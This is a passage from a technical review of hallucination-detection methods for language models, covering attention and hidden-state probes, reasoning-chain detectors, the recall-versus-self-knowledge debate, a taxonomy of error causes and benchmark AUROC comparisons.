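When a model answers from a supplied document, attention weights give a simple measure of how much of the answer came from that document. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) describes an earlier method, Lookback Lens, that compares how much each attention head attends to the context with how much it attends to the text the model has already generated. A head is one of several attention mechanisms that work in parallel within a layer. A classifier then learns which ratios tend to accompany hallucinations.

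ReDeEP, published in 2025, also measures how much the model draws on memory. It gives each token of the answer two scores. The context score reflects how closely the token's hidden state matches the parts of the document that certain attention heads focus on. The memory score reflects how much the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store much of what they learned in training, change the prediction. The estimated risk of hallucination rises with the memory score and falls with the context score.

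LUMINA, from 2026, uses different measures of how much the model relies on the documents and on its memory. For the documents, it replaces them with random ones and checks how much the next-token probabilities change. If the probabilities barely change, the model was not using the documents. For memory, it tracks how the predicted token changes from layer to layer.

These methods suit faithfulness errors such as the Sherlock Holmes reply from the start of the report, where the model ignored the passage and answered from general knowledge. But an answer from memory may still agree with the document, and a model can attend closely to a passage and still misread it. The scores may also depend heavily on the setting. In a comparison that van Dijk takes from another paper, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. *SEReDeEP*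 (2025) proposes building semantic entropy probes into ReDeEP so that differences of wording matter less.

van Dijk's own method does not distinguish the document from other text. It measures how concentrated each head's attention is by comparing the attention weights $P$ over $T$ tokens with a uniform spread:

$$D = \ln T - H(P)$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the weights. With four tokens, equal weights give $D = 0$, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45, and putting all the attention on one token gives 1.39. For each head, the method averages $D$ over the answer. A logistic regression then uses these averages to predict whether the answer is correct. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA across three small models.

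The meaning of the signal is less clear. Scattered attention could mean that the model has nothing useful to attend to, but van Dijk also suggests that hallucinations come from attention that is highly concentrated on misleading tokens. The classifier can learn either pattern for any head. The signal does not depend on a few heads, since removing the 50 most heavily weighted ones raised AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872.

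### Detecting invented entities in real time

Most of these detectors give one score to a short answer. Obeso and colleagues wanted to mark errors in long answers as the model generated them. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end. A claim may not be checkable until its sentence is complete, and claim verifiers usually reword it, which breaks the link to the original tokens.

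To get training data, they extended an existing set of prompts about ten-fold, adding biographies, court cases and requests for citations, which tend to produce many checkable details. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity in the models' answers and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels both counted as hallucinations, so an obscure but real reference could be wrongly counted as one.

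The labels are usable but noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Every token in a hallucinated entity gets the label 1, but often only part of the entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the last two digits. The training loss therefore combines a term for individual tokens with one for whole spans:

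$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

BCE is the same logistic loss as before, $w_i$ gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of others, and $s$ runs over the entities. The second term is small when at least one token in each false entity scores high and every token in each genuine one scores low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from every token and later mainly from the most informative token in each entity.

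Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, and a second probe that uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights in the model's layers. They trained the adapters together with the second probe so that the hidden states become more useful for detection. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
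|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes have a large advantage on long answers, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, because the continuations that Obeso and colleagues sampled from just before each entity may change the subject. The trivia scores overstate how well every method works, because the test kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The probes could also identify wrong mathematics solutions, which is more surprising because they were trained only on entities.

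Adapters improve detection but also change what the model writes. With no restraint on the adapters, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a judge model preferred its answers to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons. To prevent this, Obeso and colleagues penalized any change in the next-token probabilities. With a strong penalty, the MMLU score was 71.2% and detection AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.894 without the penalty and 0.854 for the linear probe.

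A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many errors in use. In long factual answers, the best probe catches 72% of invented entities at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones, so an answer with 50 genuine entities would have about five false alarms.

### What abstaining costs

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt the model as it answered SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. As soon as the probe's risk score for any token passed 0.5, the system stopped and replied "I don't know". This cut the share of questions Llama 3.3 70B attempted from 76.1% to 19.1% and raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 27.9% to 50.4%.

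The percentages hide the cost, so it helps to convert them to counts per 1,000 questions.

| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. That might be a good tradeoff where a wrong answer does serious harm, but most users would find the system frustrating, and half of the answers it still gives are wrong. Results were worse with Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker model, which went from attempting 79% of the questions to 11%, and only 11% of those answers were correct. Obeso and colleagues consider the tradeoff impractical for ordinary use.

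A model can also connect real entities incorrectly, and the method was not designed to detect such errors. For example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" contains a real institution and a real year, but may be false of the person described. The labelling system sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases.

### Following an error through a chain of reasoning

Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a step in the chain can be correct in itself but rest on an earlier mistake. Suppose a model reasons that a train leaves at 14:00, takes three hours and arrives at 16:00, and that after a 30-minute walk the traveller is home at 16:30. The second step adds 30 minutes correctly but starts from a wrong time, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag it.

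Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use two scores. The step score estimates whether the current sentence introduces an error, and the prefix score estimates whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. In the example, the step score should rise at "16:00" and then fall, while the prefix score should stay high until the model corrects the arrival time.

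For the step score, they average the hidden states of the tokens in the current sentence, with more weight on later tokens, which have more of the sentence behind them. The last token gets about 2.7 times the weight of the first. Averaging over all the reasoning so far works less well, because each new sentence then changes the average less and less. The prefix score uses the same average plus the step score, and its training includes a penalty for missed alarms:

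$$L_{\text{sync}} = \sum_t \max\bigl(0,\ c_t^{\text{step}} - c_t^{\text{prefix}}\bigr)^2\,\bigl(c_t^{\text{step}}\bigr)^2$$

If the step score $c_t^{\text{step}}$ is 0.9 and the prefix score $c_t^{\text{prefix}}$ is 0.4, the penalty is 0.20. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty is only 0.004, so weak evidence of hallucination in one sentence has little effect.

Lu and colleagues collected over 10,000 chains of reasoning from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Claude 4.5 labelled the steps. The step probe had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93, about 0.02 to 0.05 higher than SAPLMA trained on the same labels. Judging the final answer from the last prefix score was harder for Llama (AUROC 0.73) and Qwen (0.81) than for a version of DeepSeek-R1 (0.92). Accuracy for Llama was 78%, but flagging every answer would have been about 73% accurate, because about 73% of Llama's final answers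 were wrong.

Early detection would be the most useful, since it could avoid the rest of the computation, but the step probe misses the largest share of errors early in the chain. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it caught about a third of the errors in the first third of a chain and over 80% of those in the last third. However, it ranked steps better early on, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.82, so a lower threshold at the start might help.

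The prefix score also rose quickly after an error but fell slowly after a correction, often only after several good steps. Lu and colleagues treat this as a property of hallucination in long reasoning, but their method may be partly responsible. The penalty above can only push the prefix score up, and they removed chains with implausibly sudden recoveries before training.

### The case that models register their own errors

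The success of probes has led some researchers to a stronger conclusion, that a model's internal states contain knowledge of its own errors. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, make the best-known case. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A probe on the hidden states can predict errors better than the token probabilities can.
2. The signal is strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, so it concerns the answer as well as the difficulty of the question.
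3. A probe can pick the correct answer from several answers to the same question, even when the model usually gives a wrong one.
4. The hidden states must therefore contain information about correctness that the model's output does not reflect.

The evidence for the first two steps is good. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", most earlier probes would have used the model's internal state at the last token of the sentence or of the prompt, while Orgad and colleagues used its state at "Hartford". With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 at the answer, 0.71 at the last token and 0.76 at the end of the question. The best AUROC from token probabilities was 0.75. The gap was larger on mathematics, with 0.92 at the answer and 0.74 at the last token. In practice, the method needs another language model to find the answer in the text.

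The third step matters most, because a probe in an ordinary test can score well just by detecting hard questions. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one, so every candidate answered an equally hard question. The probe's picks were more accurate than the model's usual answers on all three tasks they tried. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but occasionally gave the right one.

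That last figure is weaker evidence than the smaller improvement over all questions. In this group the most frequent answer is wrong by definition, so any method that sometimes picks another answer can only improve on it. The improvement over all questions suggests that the states at the correct answer differ from those at the wrong ones, but it doesn't establish that this difference encodes truth.

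### The objection that probes detect recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject. Recall usually produces correct answers, so a probe that detects recall will appear to detect truth, but it will misclassify wrong answers that come from recalling the wrong thing.

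Suppose "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in a model's training data. If the model relies on that association, it will correctly answer that Obama taught law in Chicago but wrongly answer that he was born there. Its computation may be much the same in both cases. If the model is asked about somebody obscure, it has nothing to recall and produces a plausible guess, which is a different process and should be easier to detect.

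To test this, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B over 12,000 incomplete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

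They trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows AUROC.

| What the detector reads | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
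| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The last row is perhaps the strongest evidence against self-knowledge. Page views contain no information about the model's computation or its answer, yet they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 might therefore be detecting little more than how obscure the subject is.

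Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects, which more people are likely to ask about. They made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% about the most popular. Training Llama to refuse also worked less well for associated errors. After training on questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly. After training on questions that had led to associated errors, it refused 33% of new ones.

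The experiment doesn't fully settle the matter in favour of recall. Cheang and colleagues classed errors as associated when they depended strongly on the subject, as correct answers do, so some of the resemblance between these errors and correct answers comes from the selection. They acknowledge this for attention and show that the resemblance extends to other parts of the computation. The last-token probe still scored 0.69 and 0.63 on associated errors, where the answer's probability did no better than guessing. Those scores are too low for a useful detector, but recall alone doesn't obviously explain them. Cheang and colleagues also took the state from the last layer, while Orgad and colleagues usually found the strongest signal in middle to later layers and at the answer's tokens.

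Recall can explain much of Orgad and colleagues' evidence. When a model gives 30 varied answers to one question, the correct one may be the only answer with a strong learned link to the subject, and a probe that detects recall would pick it. Errors that the model makes consistently would be harder for such a probe to detect. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognize different patterns of error, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that the model consistently answered wrong. Recognizing these patterns is a different task from separating right answers from wrong ones, but the results fit Cheang and colleagues' findings well.

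On this evidence, hidden states contain more information about errors than token probabilities do, but probes seem to detect mostly whether the model is recalling something. A better test of the stronger claim would take a correct answer and a strongly associated wrong answer to the same question, and compare the hidden states at the answer tokens.

### Transfer to other data

If hidden states had a single, general signal for truth, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on others. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the rest. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, but they rarely did better than token probabilities, which need no training. The exceptions were mostly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. The scoring was also generous, because it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, treating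 the signal as present but reversed. Anyone who used such a probe without knowing about the reversal would do worse than guessing.

Linear probes generalized even worse in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. When trained on two of three datasets (trivia, medical exams and school mathematics), they had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.57 on the third, where 0.5 is chance.

A probe may fail to transfer because it learned the wrong direction from narrow data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the hidden states also contribute to the failure. They altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation or translation, then trained and tested new probes on the altered statements. If the states separated truth from falsehood regardless of wording, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones, but AUROC fell across four families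 of models as the statements became less like ordinary text. On simple statements, every method they tried on Llama 3.1 8B started at an AUROC of 0.96 or higher and then declined.

Some of that decline may only reflect the model's trouble understanding garbled text, but the problem also appeared on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. A probe can also be very sensitive to a single word. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, SAPLMA gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 99% chance of being true, and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" 5%.

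Obeso and colleagues' linear probe transferred much better, scoring 0.87 on medical answers and 0.86 on mathematics without training on either. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, though, semantic entropy did as well as the linear probe on mathematics, so not all of that transfer is evidence of an advantage specific to hidden states. The main reason for the better results was probably the training data, about 25,000 answers from five models on a wide range of subjects. The form of the training text also mattered. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of specialized probes on trivia questions, but probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, however many trivia examples they were trained on.

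## Which errors each level can and cannot see

A wrong answer can come from a missing fact, a false fact, a misleading prompt or unsteady reasoning, and these causes leave different traces in the text, the probabilities and the hidden states. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, separate them with a simple picture of how a language model answers. A question $x$ activates an association, which they call a key $k$, and the key leads to an answer $y$:

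$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

Let $k_r$ be the key that should lead to the right answer $y_r$, and $k_w$ a competing key that leads to a wrong answer $y_w$.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The right key leads to no clear answer: $P(y_r \mid x, k_r) \approx P(y_w \mid x, k_r)$ | In what year was the journalist Zamfir Arbore born? |
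| Wrong knowledge | The right key leads to a false answer: $P(y_w \mid x, k_r) \gg P(y_r \mid x, k_r)$ | How long can a goldfish remember something? |
| Context distraction | The right key would lead to the right answer, but the prompt favours the wrong key: $P(k_w \mid x) > P(k_r \mid x)$ | Which musician was with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars: Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart? |
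| Unstable inference | Several keys or lines of reasoning are about equally likely | What is 17 × 24 − 39? |

### Knowledge deficit

Suppose the model never learned when Arbore was born and writes "1851". The sentence reads normally, but a claim verifier can catch the error if it finds a page with the date. More samples might give 1846 and 1860, and the token probabilities would be spread over similar years. A probe on the hidden states can detect that the model is recalling little about the name. Cheang and colleagues' unassociated errors resemble this case, and both the answer's probability and the probes detected them well.

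Chat models often assign high probability to their wrong answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models gave 38 to 104 such answers each, and the post-trained ones 560 to 2,061. The chat format explains only part of the increase. When three post-trained models received the same plain prompts as their base versions, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

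These errors were most common on less popular subjects, where knowledge deficits are likely, so a guess can now look as certain as a fact. Sampling doesn't help much either. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each of these questions, 68.4% of the confident errors came back unchanged. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. It did much better in earlier studies with other models and questions, so the 0.51 may not hold elsewhere.

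They also converted the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. These predictions changed across the layers in nearly the same way for confident right answers as for confident wrong ones. Their conclusion that the internal representations give no early warning is too strong, because a hidden state can contain information that this conversion doesn't show but a trained probe might find.

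Medical image models make confident errors too. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lingshu-32B was given an image of the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine, and answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples. SelfCheckGPT, which checks for contradictions between samples, gave the answer a risk score of only 0.105 out of 1. The paper attributes this error to a lack of specialised anatomical knowledge. "Colon" is arguably more imprecise than false, but the benchmark counts any clinical inaccuracy as a hallucination.

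Agreement between samples was at least 0.8 for 20.4% of Lingshu's hallucinated answers and 8.9% of hallucinated answers across all five models tested. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on Lingshu was 0.43, worse than guessing, while the AUROC of ReXTrust, a trained detector that reads hidden states, was 0.91.

The benchmark gives no separate score for ReXTrust on the confident errors, but the overall figure sets a minimum. The total AUROC is a weighted average over the two groups of errors. Even if ReXTrust had ranked the other 79.6% perfectly, its AUROC on the confident ones must be at least

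$$\frac{0.914 - 0.796}{0.204} \approx 0.58$$

So it did better than guessing on them, though perhaps not by much. ReXTrust also had the advantage of being trained on labelled answers that the same model gave to questions from the same collection.

### Wrong knowledge

Many web pages say that goldfish have a three-second memory, although experiments have shown that goldfish remember things for months. A model that learned the myth will probably repeat it in every sample and give it high token probabilities, so neither comparing samples nor checking those probabilities is likely to reveal the error. A search for outside evidence can expose it, unless the search returns another page that repeats the myth.

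It is harder to predict what the hidden states will show. If they mostly reflect recall, as Cheang and colleagues argue, recalling a myth should look much like recalling a fact. Tan and colleagues ran the closest test, on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples. Many of these are probably errors of this kind, although the study did not determine their causes. Token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63 on them. Probes scored 0.75 to 0.86, or 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on a different set of questions. The probes did detect these errors, but less well than errors that varied between samples, where they scored 0.86 to 0.96.

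A model's self-consistent errors can be easier to detect from the hidden states of a second model that has more knowledge. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, which was given the same answers, reached 0.874.

### Context distraction

The answer to the example question is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. The model that Tong and colleagues describe has the facts it needs but fails to use them, and picks Clapton. They attribute this to "Warner Bros. Records", which fits both musicians but is more strongly linked to Clapton in the training data.

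A text checker with both biographies could catch this error, but one that searched only for Clapton's record label would find support for the wrong answer. Further samples would often repeat that answer, and the model would assign it a higher probability than the correct one.

Tong and colleagues tested whether single phrases have this much influence. They used ScientistQA, which asks a model to choose between two scientists, and took 91 wrong answers where the prompt contained clues favouring each scientist. In further samples, the model named the right scientist 37.9% of the time. Neutralizing the clue for the wrong scientist raised this to 52.4%, and neutralizing the clue for the right scientist cut it to 15.4%. Neutralizing random words instead of the misleading clue left it almost unchanged, at 38.0%. This is good evidence that individual clues cause some of the errors.

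Their detector uses the same idea:

1. It neutralizes each two-word stretch of the prompt in turn, by replacing its input vectors with an average vector. Each time, it measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes relative to a rival answer.
2. It deletes the most influential stretch and repeats the measurements on the remaining prompt.
3. A classifier combines the changes in probability with hidden states and predicts whether the answer is correct.

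If the answer was wrong, removing the misleading phrase should shift the model towards the right answer, and if it was right, removing the decisive clue should leave the model uncertain. The method uses signals from both the generation and model-internal levels.

One test used only questions for which Llama 3.1 8B had separately shown that it had the relevant facts. The paper's detector had an AUROC of 0.91. Two ordinary hidden-state probes scored 0.67 and 0.73, SelfCheckGPT 0.59 and semantic entropy 0.52. MiniCheck, which compares a claim with a document, scored 0.93, but it received the full profiles of both scientists.

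Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, also study errors on facts that a model has learned. They asked three models each question six times and counted a fact as known if all six answers were right. Then they changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or an instruction to be accurate. The models now answered between 3% and 14% of the questions about known facts incorrectly. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful responses.

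Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models still had these facts by adding a vector to their hidden states, pointing from wrong answers towards right ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The vector supplies no new facts about a particular question, so the difference supports their division between the two kinds of error. However, most of the errors on known facts remained.

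They then measured certainty in three ways, including token probability and semantic entropy, and set each threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts still counted as certain, so the certainty measures missed them. Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low did much worse on these confident errors than on the rest. This is partly inevitable, because the confident errors were selected for high certainty. More informatively, a hidden-state probe did nearly as well on the confident errors as on the others.

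### Unstable inference

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 − 39 six times, giving the correct answer, 369, in four runs and 379 in the other two. Comparing the answers reveals the disagreement, and a calculator shows which is right, but a search engine doesn't help. The token probabilities may dip where the calculation goes wrong, then look normal afterwards, since each later step can follow correctly from the mistake. Lu and colleagues' probes were good at detecting faulty reasoning steps, but the researchers didn't separate unstable errors from persistent ones.

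Context distraction and unstable inference differ in degree. When a model has the necessary facts, Tong and colleagues run the original prompt six more times. They call the error context distraction if five or six answers are wrong, and unstable inference if two to four are. If a model has a 70% chance of being wrong on each run, there is a 42% chance that its error will be labelled context distraction and a 57% chance that it will be labelled unstable inference.

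### Coverage by cause and level

In the table below, "experiment" means that researchers tested detectors on errors with a cause close to the one listed, and "argument" means that the entry rests on reasoning alone. The entries apply mainly to factual errors in short answers.

| Cause | Output level: outside evidence | Output level: several answers | Generation level: token probabilities | Model-internal level: hidden states |
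|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | Visible if a source covers the subject (argument) | Visible unless the model repeats its guess (experiment) | Often visible, but less so after post-training (experiment) | Usually visible (experiment) |
| Wrong knowledge | Visible if the source is right (argument) | Mostly invisible (experiment) | Mostly invisible (experiment) | Partly visible (experiment) |
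| Context distraction | Visible if the evidence covers every condition in the question (experiment) | Mostly invisible (experiment) | Partly visible (experiment) | Partly visible to probes, and more so if the detector also alters the prompt (experiment) |
| Unstable inference | Visible to a calculator, rarely to a search (argument) | Visible (argument) | Partly visible (argument) | Partly visible (argument) |

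### Do the causes predict which detector works best?

Tong and colleagues argue that the best detection method depends on the cause of the error. They expect prompt perturbation to work best for context distraction; uncertainty and hidden states, for unstable inference; and outside evidence, for wrong knowledge. To label the errors in several benchmarks by cause, they first tested whether the model had the necessary knowledge, for instance by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong answers to a simpler question. If the right answer got less than 25% of the probability, they recorded wrong knowledge, and if it got 25% to 75%, they recorded a knowledge deficit. Above 75%, they used the six repeated runs to identify the cause.

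The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and DROP contains questions that often require calculations from a passage. A few errors did not fit any category.

| | ScientistQA, known facts | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of errors* | | | | |
| Wrong knowledge | 0% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Knowledge deficit | 15% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
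| Context distraction | 57% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable inference | 26% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| *AUROC* | | | | |
| Prompt perturbation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| MiniCheck, comparing two answers | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The AUROC figures cover whole benchmarks, not individual causes, so the link between causes and detectors is an inference from comparing columns. ScientistQA and DROP fit the theory well. Context distraction is the most common cause in both, and prompt perturbation beats every method that doesn't receive extra documents.

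Perturbation has its best score on TriviaQA, where it should have done poorly because wrong knowledge and knowledge deficits make up 85% of the errors. One reason may be that the detector compared the model's answer with a rival, and one of the two was always the reference answer. But the AUROC was still 0.90 in a separate test without a rival answer. MiniCheck should have done best on TriviaQA, where wrong knowledge is most common, but it scored lower than the probe.

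Context distraction is nearly as common in GSM8K as in DROP, but perturbation works much less well there. Tong and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors build up over many steps and don't depend on one phrase. Their labels may also contribute, because five wrong answers out of six count as context distraction even if all five are different numbers, and SelfCheckGPT can detect that kind of disagreement.

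### Errors that no rephrasing corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by behaviour instead of cause. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without supporting documents. For each question that a model got wrong, they tried up to 30 paraphrases with several instructions and sampling settings, and gave it one of three labels:

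- It is a semantic illusion if any version of the question gets the right answer.
- It is a confabulation if every version gets a wrong answer and the model never expresses uncertainty.
- It is expressed uncertainty if no version gets the right answer but the model admits doubt at least once.

Context distraction and unstable inference should cause most semantic illusions, and wrong or missing knowledge should cause most confabulations. Testing another paraphrase can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on the true share.

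Kim and colleagues then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They labelled the questions twice, the second time with an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". The table shows results for the seven detectors based on uncertainty, first without the invitation and then with it.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
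| Share of errors | 36%, 4% | 62%, 64% | 2%, 32% |
| Average risk score | 0.54, 0.42 | 0.43, 0.42 | 0.61, 0.57 |
| Errors missed | 34%, 50% | 36%, 36% | 23%, 31% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucinations because the reader gets a warning. They conclude that many detectors mainly find answers that are openly uncertain.

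This counts less against the detectors than it seems to, because the labels describe a question across all its versions, while the detectors saw only the original prompt. If a model confidently gave a wrong birth year in response to the original prompt but said "I don't know" when another version invited it to, the question would be labeled as expressed uncertainty, even though a detector should flag the wrong year.

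The 50% miss rate for confabulations is also uncertain, because only 4% of errors kept that label after the invitation and the seven detectors' miss rates had a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues grouped these detectors by signal and found that those using internal states caught the most confabulations and those using verbal uncertainty caught the fewest. The groups are small and overlap. One of the two methods in the verbal group, UQ Heads, is also in the internal group. The comparison also uses recall, which a detector can raise by flagging more answers, including correct ones.

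### Two meanings of "confabulation"

The meaning of "confabulation" differs between papers. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist however one asks the question. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They call this a confabulation, but by Kim and colleagues' definition it is a semantic illusion, because some attempts succeed. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude misconceptions learned in training, such as the goldfish myth. By Kim and colleagues' definition, the myth is a confabulation if no rephrasing corrects it and the model never expresses doubt. If a model gives a different wrong birth year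 for Arbore every time, the error is a confabulation by both definitions.

The endoscopy benchmark adds the term "confident confabulation" for a hallucination with high agreement between samples or high token probability. So saying that semantic entropy detects confabulations is reasonable under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, but could badly mislead a reader who assumes Kim and colleagues' definition.

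### Outside evidence or internal signals for persistent errors?

Tong and colleagues recommend outside evidence for wrong knowledge, while Kim and colleagues favour internal signals for confabulations. The two papers did not test the same options, so they may not actually disagree, even though both categories contain errors that persist.

Kim and colleagues' result compares internal signals only with other measures of uncertainty. Three of their 14 methods use external knowledge, but these come from research on distilling retrieved evidence into small models, editing a model's stored facts and detecting answers that miss a question's intent. None is a dedicated checker like MiniCheck, which compares an answer with a reliable document. External knowledge did best at correcting errors and was the only approach that fixed a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%.

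Tong and colleagues tested MiniCheck, but its best results came on ScientistQA, where it received full profiles and wrong knowledge caused at most 5% of the errors. Their advice on wrong knowledge therefore rests mostly on argument rather than test results. The argument is good, because a reliable document can contradict a false belief however confident the model is.

The two recommendations are compatible. Someone with a trustworthy source should check the answer against it. Someone without one should probably use hidden states rather than sampling or token probabilities, but should expect to miss many persistent errors. A direct comparison would run a document checker and a probe on the same persistent errors and the same correct answers.

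## Accuracy, cost, latency and access compared

*OpenHalDet*, the benchmark Li and colleagues published in June 2026, tests 16 detectors from all three levels on the same answers and labels, using 17 datasets. Eight datasets contain various kinds of questions, and the rest cover retrieved passages, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and reading in several languages. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters each wrote one answer per question plus five random samples.

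The table shows AUROC for each level, first averaged over its detectors and then for its best detector. The last row averages over the seven datasets on which the researchers also ran a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Text: average | Text: best | Probabilities: average | Probabilities: best | Internal: average | Internal: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
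| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

On Llama 3.2 3B the three averages are almost identical, at 0.661, 0.665 and 0.659. The scores of individual internal detectors vary much more. CCS, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives opposite scores to contrasting versions of a statement, scored lowest at 0.57. MIND, a small neural network that reads the final layer's states for the answer, scored highest at 0.75.

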